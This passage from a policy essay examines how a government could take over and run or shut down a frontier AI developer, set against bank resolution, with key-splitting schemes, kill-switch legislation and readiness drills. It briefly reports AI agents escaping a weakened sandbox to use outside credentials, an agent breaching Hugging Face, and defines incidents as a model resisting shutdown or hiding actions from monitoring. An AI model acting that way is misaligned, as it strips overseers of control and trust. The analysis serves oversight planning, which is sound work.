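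The few dozen people would be enough for only a few months. After that, an authority would need researchers again, even just to keep an old model safe, because people who want to misuse the model keep finding new ways past its filters and attackers keep finding flaws in its software.

AI is reducing the number of people a developer depends on, and jhallard acknowledges that this could undermine the essay's main argument. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated research would be much easier, because governments know how to put pressure on executives. A patient government might therefore wait until more of the research is automated.

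Nobody knows how long AI would take to replace a developer's staff. The essay predicts that AI will take over support, operations and finance work first and software engineering next, but leaves open whether it can replace the core researchers. The last 50 people at a developer might therefore keep their leverage indefinitely.

### What a government cannot order people to do

A government can take a company's property more easily than it can make the employees work. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and American courts generally refuse to order people to carry out employment contracts. British law also forbids courts from ordering an employee to work, which applies to Quillon's researchers in Britain.

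Emergency powers do not remove this limit. The Defense Production Act lets the US president require companies to put government orders ahead of others, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. But the Act's power over contracts expressly excludes employment contracts. Officials could perhaps order Quillon to supply a service to the government first, but they could not use that power to stop its engineers from resigning. The Supreme Court has allowed military conscription, so Congress might be able to draft engineers, but that would require new legislation and would probably be challenged in court.

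A government can punish staff who destroy files or steal trade secrets, and it can offer staff money and legal protection, but it cannot easily make anyone try hard. jhallard points out that a new board can replace the chief executive but cannot force a researcher to work 80 hours a week. A reluctant engineer could follow every instruction without mentioning that the instructions were out of date.

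Staff may also be willing to do some jobs for an authority but not others. Someone who would refuse to help remove a model's safeguards might still help protect its weights from theft. The authority could therefore offer separate agreements for operating, securing and stopping the systems, each with a fixed term and a written limit on the work. Staff could sign, while the company was still independent, whichever agreements they accepted. Few might sign, and the developer would have no reason to encourage them, but officials would at least learn whether they needed to train their own people.

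### The danger of a list of names

A list of indispensable employees is valuable to competitors and spies. HSBC needed to know whom to hire, and a rival could learn that from an inventory like Quillon's. The RAND study lists bribery, extortion and seduction among the methods of theft, and all three are easier when the attacker knows whom to approach. The row showing the task only D can do would be the most useful one to an official, and also to someone who wanted to disable the company by threatening one person.

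Employees may also object to a government knowing where they work, what they know and, especially, whether they would cooperate with it. A government could use a record of who had declined to sign an agreement to identify people it considers disloyal. In Britain and the EU, data protection law would also limit what a developer could collect and send to a foreign authority.

The FDIC's rule reduces the exposure a little by identifying key staff by title, though banks must name their largest depositors. Titles protect people less at an AI developer, where "head of pretraining" may describe one person with a public profile. Quillon could give the authority a version that shows only the tasks, how many people can do each one, and who employs them, and keep the names in a sealed copy outside the company for use in a takeover. The authority could then see that only one person can renew the certificates,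 and press Quillon to train a second, without learning who D is.

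## Access credentials and the power to operate or stop the systems

An engineer who knows how to repair a failed service cannot do it without a working login. A credential is anything that proves a right of access to a system, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a small hardware device. An AI developer's credentials come in layers, so an authority could have the right people and an accurate list of the weights and still lack a layer it needed.

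### What each layer controls

The table describes a typical arrangement in general terms. Developers differ, and they publish few details.

| Layer | What it controls | What an authority could not do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account ownership | The master account under which the developer rents computers | Keep the rented machines running, or stop someone else from deleting what is on them |
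| Identity system | Which people and programs may log in, and to what | Give its own staff access, or remove anyone else's |
| Encryption keys | Whether stored files, including weights, are readable | Load an encrypted copy of a model |
| Cluster management | Which jobs run on which chips | Start, move or stop a model in an orderly way |
| Code and release signing | Which software the servers accept as genuine | Repair a fault or update a safety filter |
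| Building access | Who can reach the machines and backup drives | Guard the hardware or disconnect it |

A copy of the weights may be useless without the other layers. If the copy is encrypted, nobody can read it without the key, and a standard key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to guess. The backup of Quillon's newest model is in Britain, but the security team in the United States holds the key. If British officials seized the copy and American officials seized the key, neither government could run the model alone.

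Officials with an unencrypted copy of the model could run it on government computers, but customers' requests would not reach it. The hospital's software sends its requests to a particular internet address, with an access key that Quillon's identity service recognizes. To keep serving customers, officials would need control of the address and the identity service, or every customer would have to change its software.

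Operating the systems requires access to nearly all six layers. Securing them depends mostly on the identity system, the encryption keys and the buildings. Stopping them requires the least access, because whoever controls the cloud account can switch off every machine rented under it without being able to read the model weights. This would not stop copies running elsewhere.

### How banks keep their access

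Banks similarly depend on payment systems to send money to other banks, and the operator of one of these systems may ask a troubled bank for more collateral or for money in advance. In their 2019 guidance, the Federal Reserve and FDIC therefore expect each of the largest banks to write a playbook for keeping its access to every important payment provider. EU and UK law also generally prevents other parties from ending a contract with a bank merely because it has entered resolution, as long as the bank keeps meeting its obligations.

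After an authority takes over a bank, the payment system's operator, which is a separate organization, can deal with the new management much as it dealt with the old. At an AI developer, the company's own staff control most of the layers. The closest equivalent to the payment operator is the cloud provider, which could reset the master account after accepting proof that an authority now controls the developer. The provider could not recover an encryption key that the developer kept elsewhere.

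### San Francisco's network in 2008

The city of San Francisco once could not administer a network that it owned and that carried much of its government's data. Terry Childs, a city engineer, was the only person with the administrator passwords. In July 2008, when managers were reassigning Childs and asked for the passwords, he gave them ones that did not work. Police arrested him a few days later.

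The city had the legal right to the network and physical possession of the equipment. The network kept running, but only Childs could change its settings. Restarting the equipment was risky because he had configured some of it to lose its settings if it lost power. After more than a week in jail, Childs gave the passwords to Gavin Newsom, then the city's mayor. In 2010, a jury convicted Childs of denying the city access to its own system. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and a court later ordered him to pay about $1.5 million in restitution.

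Childs was convicted almost two years after his arrest. Criminal law may deter people from withholding passwords, but it is too slow to recover them over a weekend. Childs also argued that the people who had asked for the passwords were not entitled to them. An engineer at an AI developer could make this argument more strongly if the company's lawyers were in court that day disputing the takeover. A readiness rule should therefore specify in advance which office may receive credentials and what document it must show.

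San Francisco also had more time than an AI developer would have. An office network can run for weeks with the same settings, whereas a model service may need new filters within days and new certificates within weeks.

### Lists, sealed accounts and escrow

No known rule requires AI developers to prepare credentials for a takeover, so the designs here apply ordinary security methods to a hypothetical duty. The simplest is an inventory that contains no passwords or keys. For each credential, it records what the credential opens, who holds it, who could replace that person and when somebody last used it. Such an inventory would have shown that only one person held the credentials for San Francisco's entire network. It can reveal this problem while a manager can still order a second person to learn the system, but it doesn't help if the custodian later refuses to cooperate.

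Break-glass access is a way into a system that is kept for emergencies. A company creates an account with wide powers, locks its password or hardware key in a safe and forbids anyone to use it for normal work. If someone uses the account, the system alerts several people and records every action, and staff replace the credential afterwards. Many companies already have such accounts in case their identity system fails. An authority could ask for its own account, but the developer's administrators could remove the account's powers without needing the credential, so someone from outside the company would have to test it regularly, perhaps as part of a wider drill.

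In an escrow arrangement, an outside organization holds the credential and releases it when a stated condition occurs. Software buyers already use escrow to protect themselves if a supplier goes bankrupt. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who hands it over to the buyer if the supplier stops trading. A takeover might be harder to establish than a bankruptcy, and an agent who feared a lawsuit could wait for a judge to rule. The release condition should therefore be something the agent can check in minutes, such as an order signed by a named official and confirmed by a particular court.

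Escrow also requires upkeep. If Quillon replaces a key every month, it has to deposit each new one, or the agent will hold a key that no longer works. The agent could also misuse the key or have it stolen, since a single safe would contain everything needed.

### Splitting a key so that any three of five people can use it

A developer can avoid relying on one agent by dividing a key among several holders. In a "t-of-n" scheme, n people each hold a piece, and any t of them can recover the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a curve whose formula has t terms.

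To share a secret number s, a computer picks the other terms at random and builds the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

The first holder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), the height where the curve crosses the vertical axis, and nobody receives that point.

Suppose Quillon wants any three of five holders to be able to recover the secret 42. The computer picks 5 and 3 at random, so the polynomial is f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x². The five holders receive 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. If the first three meet, they can solve for the curve, which in their case reduces to a short sum:

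s = 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42

The second, third and fourth holders would use different multipliers and get the same answer: 6 × 64 − 8 × 84 + 3 × 110 = 42.

Two holders cannot recover the secret, because a parabola through their two points could cross the axis at any height, so any secret is still possible. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With that change, two pieces reveal nothing about the secret.

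The threshold determines both how easily honest holders can use the key and how easily a thief can. The table assumes that each of the five holders has an 80% chance of being available when needed and a 5% chance of having lost their piece to an attacker, and that what happens to one holder has no bearing on the others.

| Pieces needed | Chance that the authority gets access | Chance that an attacker gets the key |
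|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

A single holder with the whole key would give 80% and 5%, so the 3-of-5 scheme is better on both counts. The 94.2% is the sum, before rounding, of the chances that exactly three (20.5%), four (41.0%) or five (32.8%) holders are available.

Once three holders have combined their pieces, the whole key exists on one computer, and anybody who controls that computer can copy it. Newer methods let the holders use their pieces together, for example to approve an action, without assembling the key.

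### When the holders refuse together

The figures in the table depend on the holders acting independently. That assumption is reasonable if the risks are illness and lost luggage, but in a contested takeover the holders could agree to refuse together, much as OpenAI's employees acted together in November 2023.

Suppose all five holders work for Quillon, and there is a 30% chance that the staff agree to refuse as a group. In the other 70% of cases, each holder is available with probability 0.8 as before. The chance of access is then 0.7 × 94.2%, or about 66%. Giving pieces to more employees barely helps, since even with 50 holders the chance could not exceed 70%.

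Quillon could do better by choosing holders who have different reasons to refuse. If two are employees and three are outsiders, such as a court officer, a regulator and an escrow agent, the outsiders can act even when the staff refuse, provided all three are available. The probability of that is 51%. This arrangement raises the overall chance of access to about 81%.

However, those three outsiders could also open the system without a lawful takeover. If the government could put pressure on all of them, the split key would give Quillon little protection against an official who simply wanted the weights. If the holders were instead three employees and two outsiders, the staff would have a veto. Whatever the threshold, the choice of holders determines who can block a takeover, and legislators would have to decide that openly.

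Thefts can also share a cause. If all five holders kept their pieces on the same model of device, and there was a 1% chance that an attacker knew of a flaw in it, the chance of the key being stolen would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

A developer could also use separate keys for separate actions. Stopping a model might require two of the five key holders, and decrypting its weights might require four. A wrongful stop could harm patients if a hospital relies on the model, but engineers could restart it within hours, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights. Requiring only two holders for a stop would also make it harder for staff to block an urgent shutdown.

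### The AI Kill Switch Act

Federal law does not require developers to be able to stop their own models, according to the sponsors of a bill that would change this (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

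The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system and offer it to others, if they and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The text, in the sponsor's print of July 13, would have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) write rules within 90 days requiring each company to maintain the technical ability to:

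- stop the model from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk; and
- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

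The department could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing goals that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage also counts. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

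After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the system's records of its own operation), warn users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would check compliance by audit, inspection or other means. Preserving the weights would help in a later takeover. Otherwise, a company could obey a shutdown order by deleting the model, and officials could neither investigate it nor restart it for the hospitals that needed it.

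The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking DHS to reconsider would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine is about 16% of Anthropic's daily revenue, based on its annualized revenue of nearly $47 billion in May 2026. A company that believed an order was unlawful could afford to pay that for some time, though the attorney general could also sue.

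The bill has two gaps that matter for a takeover. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast's account suggests that the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. A government would probably worry most about a developer's newest unreleased model, but the duty to keep an off switch might not apply to that model until well after launch, because the revenue test is based on the previous year and a new model has no earlier revenue unless DHS counts it together with its predecessors. DHS could narrow this gap when it updates the definitions each year.

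In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to implement shutdown capabilities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. When legislators tried again in 2025, a committee proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In September 2026, Newsom revived the "kill switch" idea in an order to state agencies, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

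The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) introduced the resulting recommendations on November 18 as next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight. They would let the state order emergency shutdowns of dangerous models and would require independent oversight of developers. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

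California's recommendations also call for "verified risk-containment protocols", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on an AI risk management blog. The post argues that an order nobody can carry out is only a "paper control". It advises companies to write down how someone can disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else would stop working. A credential inventory could easily include this information, which an official would want as soon as a takeover began.

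Representatives from both parties have proposed the SAFE AI Act. Their outline of November 19 combined civil penalties with emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By December 4 the outline had become a discussion draft. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge it the strongest of three serious frontier AI bills. The commerce secretary could issue halting orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, so the government could order a developer to stop a model before most of the new oversight was in place.

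The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. These evaluators might become the officials who best understood a developer's systems, but they would need much less access to test models than to run a public service.

### Ordering a shutdown and carrying one out

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government gives the order and the company carries it out. The California and SAFE AI Act proposals take the same approach, according to published descriptions. Officials would depend on the company's cooperation and on the controls it had already built, but they would not need passwords, engineers or a copy of the weights.

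The June 2026 export-control directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone, saying that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports. The bill's requirement to be able to suspend particular users might have helped, but only if Anthropic could also have identified which users were foreign nationals.

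If a company refused, officials could have its cloud providers suspend its accounts, which might work quickly where the providers controlled the machines. Suspension would shut down the dangerous model, but also other services, such as a hospital's, and possibly the tools that watch for intruders. It would not stop any copies in the developer's own buildings or with other providers. To stop one model and leave the others running, officials would need access to the cluster-management layer and somebody who knew how to use it.

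Operating the systems is even harder than shutting them down. A shutdown can succeed with one set of credentials used once, but a running service needs many sets every day to replace failed machines, sign repairs and renew certificates. A developer could therefore comply fully with the AI Kill Switch Act and still be almost impossible for a government to run. It may be reasonable to limit governments to shutdown powers, since they could abuse these less than the power to use the models, but shutdown powers would not help an authority trying to keep hospitals connected.

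### Credentials that belong to AI agents

An inventory of employees' accounts would miss many of a developer's credentials, because programs need them too. Quillon's router, for example, has a key that lets it send requests to the model servers. AI agents make credentials harder to track, since an engineer can give an agent a key for one task and leave the key in place for months. Cancelling the engineer's account might not cancel the agent's key, so agents could keep changing code after an official had cancelled every departing employee's account.

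If the service catalogue already names each agent's keys and the person responsible, the credential inventory only has to add what each key opens and when it expires. The agent may still be able to reach more than the inventory lists. In tests that Anthropic reported in November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Because the sandbox was weakened, these figures do not measure how often agents would do this in ordinary work, but they suggest that a developer should record the credentials an agent could find as well as those it was given.

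Short-lived credentials would reduce the problem. If an agent's key expires every hour unless the identity system renews it, officials can end the agent's access by refusing the next renewal, without having to find the key. But if the router and the safety filter also depend on hourly renewals, switching off the identity system by mistake will make the hospital's service fail within the hour. Before cancelling any renewals, officials would need to know which ones keep the service and its safeguards running.

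## Information on demand, tests, and the bank failures of 2023

An official who can log in to a developer's systems may still not know what is running on them or which problem to deal with first. Banks prepare for the same difficulty by maintaining management information, the records and reports a firm can produce about its own condition, and the systems that produce them. Regulators set deadlines for producing this information and have begun to test whether banks can meet them. The failures of several banks in the spring of 2023 provide some evidence of how much this preparation helped.

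### What a bank has to produce, and how fast

An authority planning a resolution weekend needs to know what each company in the banking group owns and owes. Totals for the whole group can mislead, because cash in one subsidiary may not be available to another, as Lehman's London administrators discovered. The authority also needs a forecast of each important company's cash needs, since a bank can reopen with plenty of capital and still run out of cash within days.

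The Bank of England also appoints an independent valuer, who uses the failing bank's systems to estimate its losses. The estimate helps determine how much of the failing bank's debt the Bank of England converts into shares. If the valuer puts the losses at £8 billion and they turn out to be £12 billion, the reopened bank is £4 billion short of capital. The valuer therefore has to be able to change an assumption, such as the price of commercial property, and quickly see how much the estimate changes.

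Lawyers need a list of the financial contracts that other parties might try to end, and possible buyers need a data room. The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024) describes several timed tests of banks' ability to provide these, and Smith (2026) set more in a letter to banks' chief financial officers, *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment*. The American deadlines come from an FDIC rule on deposit records, described in Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), and from a proposal described in Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026).

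| Information | Deadline | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Which depositors have insurance | 24 hours after failure | FDIC rule of 2016, which the agency proposes to rescind |
| Forecast of cash needs over 180 days | 24 hours | Bank of England test, 2023 |
| Details of financial contracts | 48 hours | Bank of England test, 2026 |
| Debts that the authority could convert into shares | 48 hours | Bank of England test, 2026 |
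| A filled data room | 48 hours, after at least four weeks' notice | Voluntary test proposed by the FDIC |
| Documents for a new valuer | Three business days | Bank of England test, 2023 |
| Ranked list of ways to restructure the bank | Two weeks | Bank of England test, 2026 |
| Detailed plan for carrying out the chosen restructuring | Four weeks | Bank of England test, 2026 |

Banks that passed the FDIC's data-room test would pay a deposit insurance rate half a basis point (0.005 percentage points) lower, which would save about $10 million a year for a bank that pays premiums on $200 billion. A bank would repeat the test every three years and get no discount for a partly filled room. The notice period is generous compared with the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which announced its losses on a Wednesday and was under FDIC control by Friday.

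A bank could earn a further half-point discount by giving the FDIC temporary access to its general ledger and its deposit and loan records. The agency would use the access to build systems that can read each bank's data, which it expects to take four years for all the volunteers. An AI authority would need to do similar work before any takeover, because officials could make little use of a developer's records over a weekend without software that can read them.

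### How the Bank of England tests British banks

Internal auditors or outside consultants check British banks' self-assessments. The Bank of England then reviews the results and increasingly runs tests of its own.

The first assessment, in 2022, was largely desk-based, according to *Testing times require time for testing* (Smith, 2026). The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2022) covered eight banks and found "shortcomings" at three, meaning problems that might unnecessarily complicate a resolution. Central Banking's *BoE finds ‘shortcomings’ in three UK banks’ resolution plans* names the three as HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. Six banks had less serious "areas for further enhancement". No bank had a problem in the two most serious categories, which cover issues likely to impede a resolution.

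For the 2024 assessment, the Bank of England added timed tests of the same eight banks' financial preparations. On two dates in late 2023, it gave each bank 24 hours to forecast its cash needs. The resolution began on day 90 of the bank's chosen scenario in the first test and on day 65 in the second, so a bank could not send the same file again.

The Bank of England found one shortcoming this time, at Standard Chartered, according to City AM's *Biggest UK lenders including Natwest, Lloyds and Nationwide could fail safely*. It found areas for further enhancement at five banks and again nothing more serious. However, the tests exposed weaknesses that are easy to miss on paper:

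- The quality and accuracy of data, documents and management information varied substantially between banks.
- Some banks were slow to say which assets they could pledge for an emergency loan, and whether legal terms would prevent the transfer.
- Few had practiced changing several assumptions in a valuation at once.
- Some internal auditors had found minor problems but missed larger ones that the Bank of England then discovered.

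The number of banks with shortcomings fell from three to one even though the tests had become harder, which suggests progress. But the timed tests covered only the banks' financial resources, and the Bank of England treats resolvability as a matter of degree rather than something a bank passes or fails.

Banks that held "fire drills", in which directors and executives responded to events in real time, generally did better in the assessment. This is weak evidence that the drills helped, because well-run banks may be more likely to hold them. The experience with valuers is more persuasive, because when a bank had an outsider play the valuer, it discovered limits in its own systems and made clear plans to fix them.

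The third assessment is now under way. Each bank uses a scenario at least as severe as the Bank of England's 2025 stress test. In this scenario, the bank's reputation suffers from the start, and customers withdraw cash until the authorities have to step in. Banks should also consider that important staff may be missing and computer systems may fail. They had to submit their scenarios by March 2, 2026 and their reports by October 2, and the Bank of England will publish its findings on June 10, 2027.

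Several of the new tests build on one another. After a bank ranks its restructuring options, the Bank of England picks at least one difficult option, such as selling a large division, and asks for a detailed plan. The bank then has a week to draft a transitional service agreement, a contract to keep providing computing or payroll to a business it has sold. It has another week to produce the records behind a sample of that agreement, including extracts from its service catalogue. Because staff have to use the catalogue for a particular sale, this test could reveal gaps that an annual review missed.

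Smith defines realistic testing as "time-bound, end-to-end, dynamic and involving relevant decision-makers or third parties". Banks will lead more of this testing after the third assessment, and the fourth will not take place before 2029–30. That interval may suit a bank whose systems are now stable, but an AI developer could replace all its models several times between assessments.

The assessments also don't cover the authorities' own readiness, which the Bank of England tests separately. A bank could do well in all three assessments and still depend on unprepared officials.

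### American tests become voluntary

American regulators have been harsher at times. In 2016 the Federal Reserve and FDIC found that the plans of five of the eight largest banks fell short of the legal standard, according to *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (Gould, 2026). In June 2024 they found weaknesses in how four of the eight would wind down their derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on things such as interest rates. The two agencies disagreed about how serious the problem was at Citigroup.

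The four banks have since fixed these weaknesses. The agencies' May 2026 letters still emphasized operational capabilities but left the banks to decide how to refine them, according to Moore & Van Allen.

The FDIC's separate rule for insured banks currently provides for capability tests and lets the agency judge whether a plan is credible. The agency's June 2026 proposal would end both, leaving the voluntary data-room test as a partial replacement. Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* that FDIC chairman Travis Hill wants less narrative from banks and faster access to their operational data. Hill's *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* lists learning from recent bank failures among the aims of the wider reforms.

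### Four banks in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC in 2022, after its assets had passed $100 billion. According to the plan, the FDIC could sell the bank whole or in parts, in an efficient and orderly way. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it needed to raise money to cover its losses. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

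More than 90% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026), an article by a University of Michigan law professor. The FDIC first set up a temporary bank to pay out the insured deposits. By Sunday evening, the government had invoked an emergency exception to protect every depositor, and the Federal Reserve had announced a lending program for other banks. The FDIC then moved all the deposits into a bridge bank and later sold much of the business to First Citizens. The failure cost the insurance fund about $20 billion.

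According to a statement quoted by S&P Global, SVB could not quickly fill a data room with accurate and complete information, which made it harder for potential buyers to bid. A full data room would have removed that obstacle, and the bank could have practiced preparing one. It still might not have produced a buyer by Monday, because bidders would have had to price a bank during a spreading panic.

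First Republic, another California bank with a plan on file, survived seven more weeks with the help of $30 billion in deposits from other large banks. This gave the FDIC more time to look for buyers, and it sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase on May 1, the day First Republic closed. The insurance fund still lost an estimated $13 billion. It is unclear what information, if any, the bidders lacked. Gould complains that the official inquiries did not show the public clearly how the FDIC handled either resolution.

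In December 2024 the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency's readiness to resolve large regional banks was "not sufficiently mature" for consistently efficient responses. According to Gould's summary of the report, the causes included too few staff to review banks' plans and a pause in plan filings from 2018 to 2021.

Credit Suisse was better prepared. About a year before the bank failed, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had called the bank's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement", though it acknowledged that some work on valuations and restructuring was unfinished. The authorities planned to impose losses at the parent company while the subsidiaries kept running. The Financial Stability Board's review of the 2023 failures, which Zhang quotes, concluded that the Swiss authorities could have carried out this plan if they had chosen to.

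They arranged a takeover by UBS instead. Zhang reports that the deal involved $108 billion in central bank support and a $10 billion government guarantee against losses. The government also wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds, although its shareholders received something.

Missing information does not seem to explain the choice. According to the Financial Stability Board's review, the concerns included how to impose losses on investors, the wider effects of doing so, and whether customers would accept a rescued bank that stood alone. Gould quotes Switzerland's then finance minister as saying that following the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

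On Friday the Bank of England said it intended to put SVB UK, the British arm of SVB, into the modified insolvency for small banks. By Monday morning it had instead sold the whole bank to HSBC. The Bank of England reports that it wrote down SVB UK's regulatory capital in full and exposed no public funds to loss.

SVB UK was too small for the assessments that the eight large banks undergo, so its sale is better evidence of the Bank of England's readiness than of SVB UK's own. The sale was also easier because SVB's British business had become a separate company in August 2022, seven months before the failure. If it had still been a branch, the Bank of England would have been trying to sell part of an American bank that the FDIC controlled.

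### Are unused plans worthless?

Gould argues that resolution plans are compliance exercises. Several teams spend months or years writing and reviewing each one, and the result is too long and unwieldy to help the managers of a failing bank. Gould would require the largest groups to file only every five to ten years. He would prefer to move away from the FDIC's separate plans for insured banks, because banks have to use them to tell the agency how to do its job. The FDIC could then put more effort into its own abilities, such as running auctions.

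The losses at SVB and First Republic support this argument less than Gould suggests. Both banks held loans or bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose, and no resolution plan could have restored that value. Gould also cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that resolving failed banks has cost an extra $45 billion over 15 years, and worries that resolution planning contributed. But Ohlrogge dates the increase from the start of the financial crisis, several years before banks filed their first plans.

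Zhang objects that resolution deals with a single firm, so it cannot reassure depositors who fear for the whole banking system. Zhang also argues that officials will not try an untested procedure during a panic, when a mistake could cause a recession and wealthy depositors are demanding a bailout. Credit Suisse is the best evidence for this second objection. Zhang considers its troubles specific to that bank, which is the situation the procedure was designed for, but the authorities did not use it.

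Defenders of planning can reply that the capabilities matter more than the strategy in the plan. Smith, for example, emphasizes "flexible capabilities" because nobody can predict exactly how a bank will fail. The case of SVB UK supports this reply, since the Bank of England changed its strategy over a weekend and still sold the bank in an orderly way. The case of SVB also supports it, since the FDIC eventually sold much of the bank to one buyer, as the plan had envisaged, but the bank lacked the practical ability to help bidders quickly.

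First Republic does little to settle the argument, and Credit Suisse is evidence against the reply. According to the Financial Stability Board, Swiss officials had the capability but decided not to use it. Having a workable alternative might have strengthened their position in the talks with UBS, but there is little sign that it did, since UBS obtained funding, a guarantee and protection from some legal liabilities.

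Some defenders also argue that writing a plan makes a bank simpler and better run. Zhang accepts that this may happen but expects the effect to be small. A bank that has filed ten plans can revise the old one with little effort, and regulators lost credibility when they disregarded the plans in 2023. The British experience suggests that repeated testing is a partial answer, because it can keep up pressure that repeated filing may not. The large British banks fixed many of the problems from 2022 before the next assessment, and the Bank of England then found new ones by testing more closely.

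Zhang proposes giving officials practice in using the resolution regime for the largest groups when less is at stake. Congress could do this by extending the regime to groups with perhaps $25 billion in assets. Experience helped the Federal Reserve with emergency lending. It created six programs over nine months in the 2007–08 crisis, but 13 in two months during the pandemic, partly because staff could reuse the earlier designs.

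Officials facing a crisis at an AI developer would also be tempted to repeat what they had done before. If they had only ever sent letters ordering a company to restrict a model, they would probably send another letter, even if they had the legal power to do more. They could gain experience at low risk by practicing on an old model with few users.

### An information pack for an AI developer

SVB's failure showed that an untested plan is weak evidence of capability, and the same lesson applies directly to AI developers. A developer might have an impressive weights register, service catalogue and set of written procedures, but nobody would know how well they worked until someone had used them under a deadline.

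No known rule requires AI developers to produce an information pack within hours or to run the drills described below. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The table shows what Quillon, the invented developer, might have to send to the receiving authority.

| Part of the pack | Contents | Deadline | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open incidents | Suspected break-ins, missing weights, failed safety filters and agents that exceeded their permissions, with the person handling each | 2 hours | Compare it with the security team's alerts |
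| Deployed models | Every model in use, where it runs, which critical customers depend on it and whether its filters are working | 2 hours | Send test requests to a sample |
| Running training jobs | The purpose, location and number of chips of each job, its last checkpoint and who can pause it | 4 hours | Compare it with cloud providers' records of busy chips |
| Register extract | The location, custodian and key holder of each finished model and recent checkpoint | 8 hours | Recalculate the fingerprints of a few copies |

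Each entry would also name the Quillon company responsible, so that officials could address an order to the right one. The deadlines are shorter than most of the banks' deadlines because a takeover might begin with a theft or a model behaving dangerously. A theft could take only minutes, so the deadlines are still far too long to stop one in progress, but the pack would help officials decide on the first evening which buildings to guard and which jobs to pause.

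### Drill one: produce the pack

An inspector would ask for the pack without notice, sometimes at night or on a weekend. Quillon would pass if:

- all four parts arrived on time;
- no more than one of 50 randomly chosen entries was wrong; and
- the pack included every one of 20 jobs that the inspector had picked from the cloud providers' records.

The 50-entry check separates good records from bad ones fairly well. Quillon would pass about 91% of the time if 1% of all entries were wrong, but only about 3% of the time if 10% were wrong. The sample can't reveal missing entries, so the inspector needs the 20 outside records to look for them. A job on Quillon's own computers could still escape both checks, because no cloud provider would have a record of it.

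The incident list is the hardest part to check. Engineers may disagree about whether a strange log entry is an incident, and managers may be tempted to leave out embarrassing cases. The inspector could plant a harmless fake intrusion a day before asking for the list and see whether it appears.

### Drill two: restore a model in a clean environment

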